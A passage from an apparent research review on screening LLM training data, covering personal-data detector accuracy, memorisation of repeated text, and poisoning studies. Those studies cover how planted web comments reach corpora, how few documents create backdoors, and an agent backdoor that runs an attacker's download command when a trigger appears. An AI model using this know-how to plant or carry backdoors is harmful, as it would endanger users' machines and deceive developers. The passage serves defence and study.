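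Compute requirements therefore determine much of what developers do. According to Minamoto and colleagues, the first Dolma corpus relied on pattern rules, and its successor Dolma 3 used a language-model filter only for certain parts, such as PDFs. They suggest running a lightweight classifier over everything and a more compute-intensive one over whatever the first flags. This works well for removing false positives, but the second classifier never processes what the first one missed, so the recall of the whole system can't exceed that of its first stage.

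### How often detectors are wrong

A detector's recall is the share of sensitive items it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless records it wrongly flags. Many studies report precision instead, which is the share of flagged items that are sensitive. If sensitive items are rare, a detector can have a tiny false-positive rate and still have poor precision, because even a small fraction of the harmless records can outnumber the sensitive items it catches.

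*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records that covered 25 languages and 51 types of personal information. The most sensitive types included health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. The overall score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Detector | Method | Recall on the most sensitive items | Overall score |
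|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Pattern rules and entity recogniser | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| GLiNER | Entity recogniser | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Entity recogniser | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | Large language model | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Large language model | 0.77 | 0.64 |

Presidio scored very poorly on this test because it missed many of the 51 types almost completely. The result is less worrying for a team that only wants to find email addresses. A language model wrote the test records, which may have made them easier for other language models to read. Even so, the best detector missed almost a quarter of the most sensitive items.

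The gap between the methods was even wider for partial items, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a Social Security number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 84% of these. Presidio caught only 2%, compared with 23% of items written in full.

Names and addresses are harder to detect than numbers because they vary so much between cultures. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) evaluates the detector of that name on 32 test sets and reports average scores of 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, but only 0.49 for addresses and 0.40 for people's names. On most of the personal-data tests, the detector's recall was between 0.70 and 0.85 and its precision was between 0.31 and 0.54, so roughly half to two-thirds of what it flagged was harmless.

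Results also depend on the language. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025), entity recognisers scored 0.26 on Polish text, the language model GPT-4o scored 0.49, and a hybrid system called RECAP scored 0.60. Across all the languages in the study, their recall was 0.36, 0.44 and 0.61. The study acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the recognisers had labels for fewer kinds of item. But a team that measured recall only on English would probably overestimate how well it protected Polish speakers.

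Good test scores may not carry over to a real corpus either. Minamoto and colleagues' best classifier scored above 0.95 on precision and recall on held-out parts of their labelled data. They then ran it on a million real web texts and had two people check a sample of what it flagged. Only 45% to 47% of the sampled texts contained a protected fact about an identifiable person. Nearly all the rest were on a related subject, such as general advice about an illness. The original test was easier partly because its harmless examples were texts that two other models had both labelled harmless.

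One way to compare detectors more realistically is to fix their false-positive rate on everyday text first. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares how much each detector catches when it may flag only 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat. According to the paper, detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag a lot of harmless text. A team could run the same check on its own corpus before choosing a detector.

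### Deleting, masking or replacing

When a detector flags a phone number, the team can delete the whole document, mask the number with a label such as "phone number", or replace it with an invented number.

| Choice | Effect on the rest of the document | What the model learns | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the document | It disappears | Nothing from this page | A good document |
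| Mask the item | It stays | To write the label where a number belongs | A gap in a good sentence |
| Replace the item | It stays | The usual format, with a false detail | A false detail in a good sentence |

Deleting the whole document is the safest option for the person concerned, because it also removes clues in the surrounding text. But it is wasteful when precision is low. If the Pile's compilers had deleted every document in which the phone rules found a match, most of those matches would have been false. The losses would also be uneven, because small businesses and local clubs put phone numbers on their pages more often than novelists do.

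Masking keeps the rest of the sentence, which may be enough to identify the person. CommonPool's compilers blurred the faces that their software detected in its images, and found that models trained with and without blurring performed about equally well. But the models trained on blurred images could still classify people's race and gender much better than chance. They may have used other clues, or learned from faces that the software missed. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million. Masking text may similarly reduce ability slightly and still leak some information, but this is only an analogy with images.

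Replacing personal data with invented values keeps the text natural. The compilers of Common Corpus, an open training set, did this with the personal data that Presidio and their own patterns detected, according to Minamoto and colleagues. Someone who gets a phone number out of the model then can't easily tell whether it is real. However, an invented number may belong to somebody. False alarms also do more damage than with masking. If the software mistakes 2147483647 in a code sample for a phone number, masking leaves an obvious hole, but replacement introduces a plausible error that the model may learn. A sensible compromise might be to mask anything detected in code and use replacement only in ordinary prose.

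A better remedy for access keys is to have the service that issued them cancel them, which makes them harmless in every corpus that contains them. Truffle Security couldn't realistically contact the owners of some 12,000 websites, so it went to the services whose customers were most affected, and together they cancelled or changed several thousand keys. This remedy doesn't work for personal information such as medical histories.

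### Why repeated text is easier to recover

Each time a model trains on a passage, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make each next token a little more likely. A passage that appears a hundred times gets a hundred adjustments. Repetition matters less for an ordinary sentence, because the model can predict much of it from grammar and general knowledge. A phone number has almost no pattern to learn, so the model learns it mainly through repetition. Removing copies of a passage reduces the number of adjustments.

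*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more than half of the documents in some popular corpora have at least one duplicate. Researchers have known for some years that duplication strongly increases memorisation, and a newer experiment suggests that partial repetition also contributes to it.

In that experiment, reported in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-2-XL, a fairly small older model, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, each exactly once. They then gave the model 25,000 short prompts of random web text and noted which addresses appeared in its output. Some addresses appeared only after the model had trained on other material. The researchers found 177 of these and repeated the relevant stretch of training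 without any text that overlapped with the names in the addresses, such as another person's address with the same first name. After this change, 167 of the 177 (94%) no longer appeared.

Deleting duplicate documents removes only some of the repeated secrets and personal data. Of the working keys that Leon describes, 63% were on more than one page, and one appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. If those pages differ in other respects, a search for near-identical pages won't match them. The Olmo team also removed repeated passages, but only those of 500 bytes or more, which is much longer than a typical key or phone number. A team could count how often each detected item appears and remove the most frequent ones first, even those detected with low confidence.

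When developers deliberately repeat their best pages in the training data, as the Olmo team did, they also repeat any phone number the detector missed on those pages.

### How removing one person's data can expose another's

Borkar and colleagues also tested what happens when people ask a developer to remove their data. They removed every email address they had extracted, retrained from the original model and used the same prompts again. The removed addresses no longer appeared, but new ones did. It took four rounds of removal and retraining before no new addresses appeared. Removing a random tenth of all the addresses had a similar effect. Because retraining involves some chance, they also trained five more models on the unchanged data, and these exposed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a removal.

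The newly exposed addresses were apparently already at risk before any removal, since the original model assigned them a higher probability than addresses that never appeared. Once the most strongly memorised addresses were gone, these were the next most likely to come out. A developer that honours one person's removal request can therefore make somebody else's address easier to extract, and that person has no way of knowing.

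Another of the paper's experiments suggests instead that removing a lot of personal data protects the people whose data remains. The researchers trained ten models on increasing numbers of addresses, from a tenth of the collection to all of it. Using one common way of generating text, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half the collection and 283 from the one trained on all of it. People whose addresses were in the data from the start also became more exposed as the researchers added other people's, by a factor of up to about 7.5.

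Subramani and colleagues later cited the paper as a reason to filter more, because better filtering can also protect people whom the filter missed, while Hong and colleagues cited it as a warning that removing data can expose what is left. Both findings can be true, because having less personal data reduces leakage overall, but the remaining leakage can move to different people. It seems best to remove as much personal data as possible from everyone before training. After a batch of deletion requests, the developer should test the new model for leaks about everyone, not only the people who asked.

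It is uncertain how large these effects are in a big commercial model, because the experiments used only email addresses and further trained fairly small models instead of pretraining them from scratch. If the results carry over, replacing real email addresses with invented ones that use common first names may add the kind of overlapping text that helped the model reproduce other people's addresses. Masking the addresses wouldn't have this side effect.

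### Phone numbers in a billion documents

Suppose that 1% of the invented company's billion documents, or 10 million, contain a phone number, and that its detector has a recall of 95%. The detector would find 9.5 million of these documents and miss 500,000. The number missed depends heavily on both assumed percentages.

| Share of documents with a phone number | Recall | Documents still containing one |
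|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 100,000 |
| 1% | 95% | 500,000 |
| 1% | 70% | 3,000,000 |
| 0.07% | 95% | 35,000 |

The 1% figure is a guess. At the rate that Subramani and colleagues estimated for the Pile, a corpus of the company's size would contain about 670,000 phone numbers, so at most 0.07% of its documents would contain one. That rate is surely too low for the company, because it covers only North American numbers that the rules found, and the Pile contains many academic papers and other texts that rarely include phone numbers. The true share could well lie between the two figures. The company could measure this share by having staff read a few thousand randomly chosen documents, which would also give it an unbiased estimate of recall.

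A recall of 95% is also optimistic. It would be reasonable for numbers in a standard national format, but the OpenAI filter's recall was only 70% to 85% on most personal-data tests. The calculation also assumes one number per document. If a club's contact page lists ten numbers and the detector has a 95% chance of catching each, there is a 40% chance that it misses at least one.

A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two detectors with 95% recall and unrelated errors would together miss 25,000 documents. If both were pattern rules that couldn't handle numbers written out in words, both would miss every such number. The numbers left in the data would then belong mostly to people who write them that way, or who live in countries whose formats the rules don't cover.

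The company also has to decide how much harmless text it is willing to damage. It has 990 million documents without a phone number. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag 990,000 of them, which is tolerable beside the 9.5 million correct detections. At 1%, it would flag 9.9 million, so more than half of all flagged documents would contain no phone number. That might be acceptable if the company masks only the flagged text, but probably not if it deletes the documents.

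### What detectors cannot see

These figures cover only items that a detector could in principle recognise. A neighbourhood forum post might say that the woman at the end house has stopped driving since her seizures began. It contains no name, number or address, but everybody on the street would know who she is. A language model could detect the medical detail, but it would have to guess whether any reader could identify her. Even when a text includes a name, Minamoto and colleagues found it hard to connect the name with a sensitive fact, because the two are often far apart and may concern different people.

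Detectors also can't determine whether a person agreed to the disclosure. In the résumés that Hong and colleagues examined, applicants had included referees' contact details, a father's name and children's birth dates. A detector could flag the birth dates, but nothing in the text shows whether the children, who may now be adults, would object. The researchers also found a photograph of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, captioned with the child's full name and condition. The parents may have agreed to its publication in a news story years before anyone thought of training a model on it.

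Provenance records show only which account posted a text. If a woman asks the company to delete everything about her illness, the records won't help staff find a thread in which her brother asks strangers for advice about "my little sister" and her illness.

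## Estimating how much hostile text gets in and what it does

A team can't simply count the hostile records in its corpus, because a sentence written to change a model's behaviour may look like any other sentence. Software can find a phone number by its format, but such a sentence may have no format to search for. The team can instead estimate two things: the chance that text planted on the web reaches the corpus, and the effect of that text on the trained model, including whether it lasts through post-training.

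### From a comment box to a corpus

Graf and colleagues call their method for the first estimate HALFLIFE. It follows a planted comment through three stages and multiplies the chances of getting through each one:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The first figure is 3.4%, from their scan of 181,857 crawled pages. To measure the other two without harming anyone, they used stored copies of pages instead of posting on live sites. They replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the tools the Olmo team had used for Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments. The filters then kept only 5.5% of the pages. General rules about length, symbols and repetition kept 28.8%, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the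 pages that remained.

Multiplying 0.034 by 0.719 by 0.055 gives about 0.0013, so a planted comment would reach the corpus from 0.13% of crawled pages, or about one in 750. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of the finished corpus. It also assumes that the attacker comments on every page that allows comments.

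The 0.13% figure also makes the attack look harder than it is, because most of the failures are pages with no comments. In one set of experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 random pages but post only about 6,300 comments, since roughly 4% of posted comments get through (0.719 × 0.055). An attacker who posted only on English pages would get perhaps 10% through, because the test for English would rarely reject those pages.

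Other factors lower the estimate. Many sites have protections against automated posting that don't show up in a stored page. HALFLIFE also has no term for moderators who delete a comment before the crawler arrives. Most sites also require an account to comment. Of the 372,883 pages with comments that Graf and colleagues count in an appendix, evidently from a larger scan, only 84,429 (23%) accept comments without an account. If the attacker could use only those pages, the overall chance would fall to about 0.03%.

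The filters barely distinguished planted comments from real ones. They passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' verdicts as feedback, but the revised comments weren't significantly more likely to get through. Both results are probably due to the filters scoring whole documents, since one comment is a small part of a page.

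All these figures describe one pipeline. Another developer may crawl different pages and filter them differently. The choice of quality filter alone could matter a lot, because comment and forum text makes up almost three times as large a share of the DCLM filter's selection as of FineWeb-Edu's. Developers who train models in less common languages may also be more exposed, because an attacker needs fewer comments to make up a noticeable share of the text in those languages.

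### Removing comments, blocking advertisements and rewriting pages

Graf and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that text extraction recognise comments and treat them differently from the rest of the page. Nobody has measured how well this would work, but suppose it removed 90% of the comments that now survive extraction. The survival figure would drop from 71.9% to 7.2% and the overall chance from 0.13% to 0.013%. Our attacker would have to post 63,000 comments instead of 6,300.

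This improvement may be smaller than it sounds. An attacker can post ten times as many comments mostly by running the same program for longer, although this also gives moderators ten times as many chances to notice. The calculation also assumes that the extractor misses a random tenth of comments. It would probably work well on WordPress, which Graf and colleagues found on 85% of pages with comments, and badly on unusual systems. An attacker who worked out which systems it missed could post only on those, and the extractor would then provide hardly any protection.

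Graf and colleagues tested advertisements as a route for hostile text. They examined more than a million advertising slots in stored pages and found that 93% were empty placeholders that a browser would fill later. None contained a text advertisement. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the pages' scripts, as some newer crawlers do. Most of the slots now filled, but usually with a separate frame whose contents the surrounding page can't read. About 6% contained ordinary text, and they found that no advertiser had written any of it. The study covered only advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which a site's owner approves and publishes as ordinary text.

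Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of hostile text in pages that had passed all the filters, using at least 250 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page paragraph by paragraph.

| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
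| A trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a word-for-word repeat of the question | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by an answer to a harmful request | 6.7% |
| A claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a passage and discards whatever looks like noise, so it tends to destroy triggers made of odd strings. In the third row, for example, the harmful answers survived 70% of the time, but without the trigger they no longer formed a backdoor. Paraphrasing is much less useful against a false claim in fluent English, because the claim is part of the meaning.

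### How much poison a model needs

Most early experiments on poisoning language models added the hostile text after pretraining, because pretraining is expensive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead trained models from scratch on poisoned data, then gave them ordinary post-training on clean data. The models had between 604 million and 7 billion parameters, and each was trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them hostile.

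The researchers tried four attacks, and three still had a measurable effect after post-training. One made the model write gibberish when it saw a trigger, and this worked on up to 100% of prompts. Another made the model repeat its private instructions after a trigger. A third had no trigger and made the model favour certain products or state certain falsehoods, such as that California is larger than Texas. The fourth was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, but it failed. The trigger changed the model's output, often into incoherent text, but the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones. The gibberish attack was the only one the researchers tried with smaller amounts of hostile text, and it still worked when just 0.001% of the tokens were hostile.

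Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could control 0.1% of a corpus. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for the original OLMo models, and Carlini and colleagues had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. Multiplying these shares gives about 0.27% of the corpus. In Dolma 3, Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the training mix, so the same calculation gives at most 0.0026%. But the mix is so large that this is still about 154 million tokens, more than the 100 million hostile tokens in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Whether Wikipedia has become a safer source therefore depends on whether the share or the amount of hostile text matters.

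Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the two in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mostly following a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each corpus and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

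The experiment used the gibberish attack because it can be measured during pretraining, before the model has learned to follow instructions. The score was how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

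The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the standard corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Although the share fell more than twentyfold, the attack worked about equally well, perhaps because the trigger string appears nowhere in the clean text, so nothing there contradicts the rule the model learns about it. In every run, the backdoor took hold after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

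Because planting gibberish is low-stakes, Souly and colleagues also tried a behaviour that requires more skill. They continued training Pythia-6.9B, an open model, on data that included text that switched from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

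### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a developer trains the model on example answers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones they needed. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In that test, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the model switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the data set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

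These numbers depend on the training settings. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the parameters. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the start, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. A team can be fairly confident that adding clean data doesn't dilute the poison much, but the figures of 250 and 90 may not hold under other training settings.

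It is also unclear how many of these backdoors would reach a finished product. Souly and colleagues say they haven't shown an attack that survives realistic post-training. In a small test, they fine-tuned the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples sharply weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. The test favoured the defence because the clean examples taught the opposite of the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted could choose such examples only by luck.

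### Count and rate

Percentages can make a large dose of hostile text sound small. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. In the invented company's corpus, it would be 840 million. Percentages also make large corpora look safer than they are. If an attack needs a fixed number of posts regardless of corpus size, every new source the company adds gives attackers more places to post without raising that number.

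Graf and colleagues' own training experiments fit this view, although they report the amount of hostile text as a rate. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text claiming that one brand was better than its rival, and measured how much more often the models preferred the promoted brand. They gave larger models more data, so the same rate meant more hostile text for a larger model. The token counts below are the rate multiplied by the approximate size of each corpus.

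| Model | Poison rate | Hostile tokens | Shift towards the favoured brand, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points |
| 65M | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709M | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65M | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 1.3B | 0.01% | 5.2 million | 18.7 points |

The second and third rows differ tenfold in rate but have similar counts and effects, and so do the last two. This is suggestive at best, because model size varies along with everything else here. But the count still predicts the effect better than the rate does, even for a behaviour other than gibberish and without a trigger.

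Document counts are also an imperfect measure because documents vary in length. Graf and colleagues combine their 0.13% with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents to estimate how many pages an attacker would have to target. But Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a planted comment of 37.5 words is about 47 tokens. If the total amount of hostile text matters, matching 250 long documents would take about 9,000 comments in the corpus, and an attacker would have to post some 230,000. If only the number of separate encounters matters, 250 comments might be enough. None of these experiments varied the poison's length while keeping the number of documents fixed, so nobody knows which estimate is closer.

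Repetition adds to the uncertainty. In the Olmo team's illustration, the best-scoring pages appear seven times in training. If a repeat counted as much as a new document, 36 planted comments on such pages would be enough for the model to encounter planted text at least 250 times. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether repeats count this much, and it would be unwise to assume that they are harmless.

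### A backdoor in an agent

Gibberish after a trigger would annoy a user, but an attacker gains little from it. An attack on an agent, a model that acts through software as well as writing answers, could do more harm. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* whether poison in the pretraining text alone could make an agent run an attacker's program on its user's computer.

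They trained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of which 0.1% were hostile. They then trained each model further, using only clean data, to act as an agent that carries out requests by writing commands for a computer's command line. Each model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by trial and error on command-line tasks with automatic scoring. The planted behaviour was to write a command that downloads and runs whatever program the attacker has put at a certain web address. The attacker can therefore change the program without touching the model again.

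The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string that never appears in normal text, so the attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without any help from the attacker.

They tested each model on about 1,000 prompts per trigger, running each prompt 32 times. Their main score counts a prompt as a success for the attacker if the command appeared in at least one of the 32 answers. The table also gives the success rate for a single attempt. All figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

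| Model | Ordinary string, 32 tries | Ordinary string, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7B | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4B | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try score by arguing that a deployed agent serves many users and the attacker needs only one success. This is fair if the trigger comes up often. For a single user who types the path once, the relevant figure is about 51%. The test counted an attack as successful if the command appeared in the model's output, and didn't run the command on a victim's machine. But a language model checked samples of the commands and judged that nearly all of them would have worked.

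Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model, and were about as good as the clean model at command-line tasks. Without the trigger, the finished poisoned agents wrote the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of answers. Clean models never wrote it, with or without the trigger.

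Part of the difference between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from how well the attacker's command suited the task, because the prompts differed in more than the trigger. The ordinary-string prompts were requests to set something up, where downloading and running a script is normal. The rare-string prompts were unrelated chores, such as checking which files had changed, and the researchers deliberately left out any request to download or install. The results therefore don't show that ordinary words make stronger triggers in general, though the high figure is still alarming because people do ask agents to set things up.

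The attack was much less effective at lower doses. At 0.1%, the corpus held roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, compared with 0.8% with 50,000 documents. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers attributed the higher rate at the lower dose to noise. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered both triggers and all three model sizes.

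This result conflicts with Souly and colleagues' less than it seems to. Hu and colleagues' documents were only about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them contain an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. An exact command is also harder to learn than gibberish, and Hu and colleagues measured success after three stages of clean post-training. The result is still good evidence that 250 documents aren't enough for every backdoor, and a team shouldn't quote the number without naming the backdoor's behaviour.

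### Why one effect faded and the other grew

In Graf and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning removed more of the planted preference in larger models. The 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about 14%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the backdoor strongest in the largest model. It is unclear which trend would hold for models larger than those in either study.

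| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Preference for a brand, with no trigger | A harmful command after a trigger |
| Model sizes | 65M to 1.3B | 0.6B to 4B |
| Hostile tokens at 0.1% | 2.6 million to 52 million, rising with size | 100 million at every size |
| Measure | Which of two answers is more probable | Whether the command appears |
| Result for a clean model | A little over 50% | 0% |
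| Clean post-training | Example answers | Example answers, preference pairs, trial and error |

The difference in scale can't be the whole explanation, because the model sizes overlap. At 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, hardly any of the planted preference survived fine-tuning. As model size increased from 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, the backdoor's success rate in 32 tries rose from 13.1% to 51.9%.

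The amount of hostile text doesn't explain the difference between the two studies well either. Graf and colleagues' larger models were trained on more hostile text than the smaller ones, yet its effect faded more in them. At the top of the range, the amounts in the two studies differ only by a factor of two.

The choice of measure affects how large the results look. Running a prompt 32 times raises a 1.8% chance to 10.5%, but repeated runs don't magnify a slight lean towards one brand in the same way. Graf and colleagues also tested only 20 new comparisons for each of three pairs of brands, so the 2.6-point shift that remained in their largest model could easily be noise. But Hu and colleagues' trend with size also appears in single attempts, so it isn't a result of the measure they used.

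The behaviour itself seems the most likely cause. Fine-tuning data contains many ordinary questions and balanced answers, and a larger model may be better at applying that balance to a question about two car makers. But the data doesn't include the attacker's trigger, so it doesn't correct the backdoor. Hu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that clean training teaches the agent to use its tools without correcting the false rule it learned earlier.

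Zhang and colleagues' results complicate this, because their planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, while their backdoor for harmful requests did not, even though it had a trigger. One possible reason is that safety training includes harmful requests, so it directly counteracts that backdoor. Another is that their hostile documents imitated conversations in which a chatbot misbehaves. Hu and colleagues tried both this form and ordinary prose that states the rule as a fact. With the ordinary string, the largest model's success rate was 3.2% for imitation conversations and 92.7% for prose. A harmful-request backdoor planted in prose might have lasted longer, but nobody in these studies tried it.

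To settle this, someone would have to plant both behaviours in the same series of models, at the same doses and with the same post-training. Until then, a team can reasonably expect post-training to weaken a planted opinion, though not always to remove it. The team shouldn't count on post-training to remove a backdoor. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad in much larger commercial models, but they measured the trend only up to 4 billion parameters.

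The form of hostile text also affects how much of it gets in. Prose that states a rule looks like ordinary writing, so filters for chat transcripts or gibberish would miss it. Graf and colleagues' rewriting test suggests that the gist of such prose might also survive paraphrasing. It would be worth testing whether paraphrasing removes the exact web address in Hu and colleagues' attack, as it might.

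### Attempts outside the laboratory

People have already tried to get corrupted text into training data. In January 2026, The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a project whose anonymous organisers ask website owners to serve code with subtle errors to AI crawlers. The organisers want to damage the models because they consider the technology dangerous. Because the campaign is public, developers can look for its material, at least until somebody changes it.

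State-linked propaganda is a larger effort. The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that republish articles in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites are awkward for people to use and seem to attract few readers, so the non-profit suspected that they were partly meant for AI crawlers.

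Tests of whether this works have given very different results. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The chatbots mostly referred to those sites on narrow topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered.

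Neither test shows that the articles changed a model through training. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, and they can repeat a Pravda article they find there even if it was never in their training data. In NewsGuard's test, some answers linked directly to the network's pages, which suggests that they came from live search. The distinction matters because a developer can quickly block a site from a chatbot's search results, but can't easily remove what a model has already learned.

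To show an effect through training, a researcher would have to turn search off and compare models trained before and after the articles appeared, or with and without them. Outsiders usually can't do this, because developers don't publish enough about their data. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind for either campaign. The nearest thing to real-world evidence is probably the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which was most likely an accident.

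The absence of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor would produce no symptoms until someone used the trigger, and researchers avoid live experiments because they could harm real users. But campaigns like Pravda aim for visible effects on popular chatbots, so if they had substantially changed many models through training, there's a fair chance someone would have noticed.

### What the invented company could measure

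In the invented company's corpus, 250 poisoned documents would be one in four million. By Graf and colleagues' figures, an attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments to plant a gibberish backdoor, or far more if comments are too short to count as full documents. If the company used only a tenth of the pages that passed its filters, the number would rise to 63,000. Getting 500,000 documents into the corpus, as in Hu and colleagues' main experiment, would take more than 12 million comments even if the company used every page. An attacker could probably post the smaller numbers of comments, but moderators and search engines might well notice 12 million. An attacker who owned many websites could publish the text there instead.

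The company can make the first estimate with its own pipeline by inserting harmless marked comments into stored copies of a few hundred thousand crawled pages, running its extraction and filters, and counting how many of the comments remain. It could repeat the test on forum threads and code comments, which HALFLIFE's published figures don't cover separately. It would still have to guess how often real sites reject or delete hostile posts.

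Estimating what hostile text does takes more work than estimating how much gets in. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training runs at several doses, such as a made-up word that might cause the model to answer in rhyme, then check which ones remain at the end of training. Developers could try this in a smaller model first, but the disagreement over model size makes it risky to assume that the full model would behave the same way. A test with rhymes also wouldn't show how many documents an attacker would need to cause something worse.

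## Screening out hostile records

The rules and classifiers that clean a web corpus keep pages with planted comments almost as often as pages with real ones. To remove hostile records, a team has to add filters designed to find them. Each filter measures some property of the text, such as how predictable its wording is, and misses hostile text that is normal in that respect.

### What each filter measures

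| Filter | What it measures | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier | Resemblance to samples of good text | Well-written falsehoods, and a bad comment on a good page |
| Test for improbable text | How well a language model predicts the wording | Hostile text in ordinary prose |
| Outlier detection | Distance from other records in a model's internal representation | Hostile records that resemble some honest ones |
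| Language-model judge | The meaning of one record | Records that are harmless on their own |
| Comparison of many records | Repeated passages, unusual word counts, accounts that act together | Campaigns that vary their wording and accounts |

A test for improbable text uses a language model to calculate how likely each word is, given the words before it. A random string followed by gibberish gets a low probability, so this test should catch the simplest backdoors. It would probably miss the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in ordinary prose.

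A five-token trigger hardly changes the average score of an 840-token page, so the team has to score short passages instead. If it split each page into 42 passages of 20 tokens, and the test wrongly flagged one honest passage in a thousand, about 4% of honest pages would contain at least one false alarm. Product codes, surnames and lines of code would probably cause many of these.

A language-model judge can recognise a planted instruction, or a false claim on a subject it knows about. But Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that attackers can hide a text from safety classifiers by changing its formatting, characters or language while keeping its meaning. They recommend converting text to a standard form and combining several kinds of check. A judge that reads one record at a time also can't detect that a thousand accounts have posted the same recommendation. The team can find such repetition by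 comparing records before it deletes duplicates.

### Why varied data hides outliers

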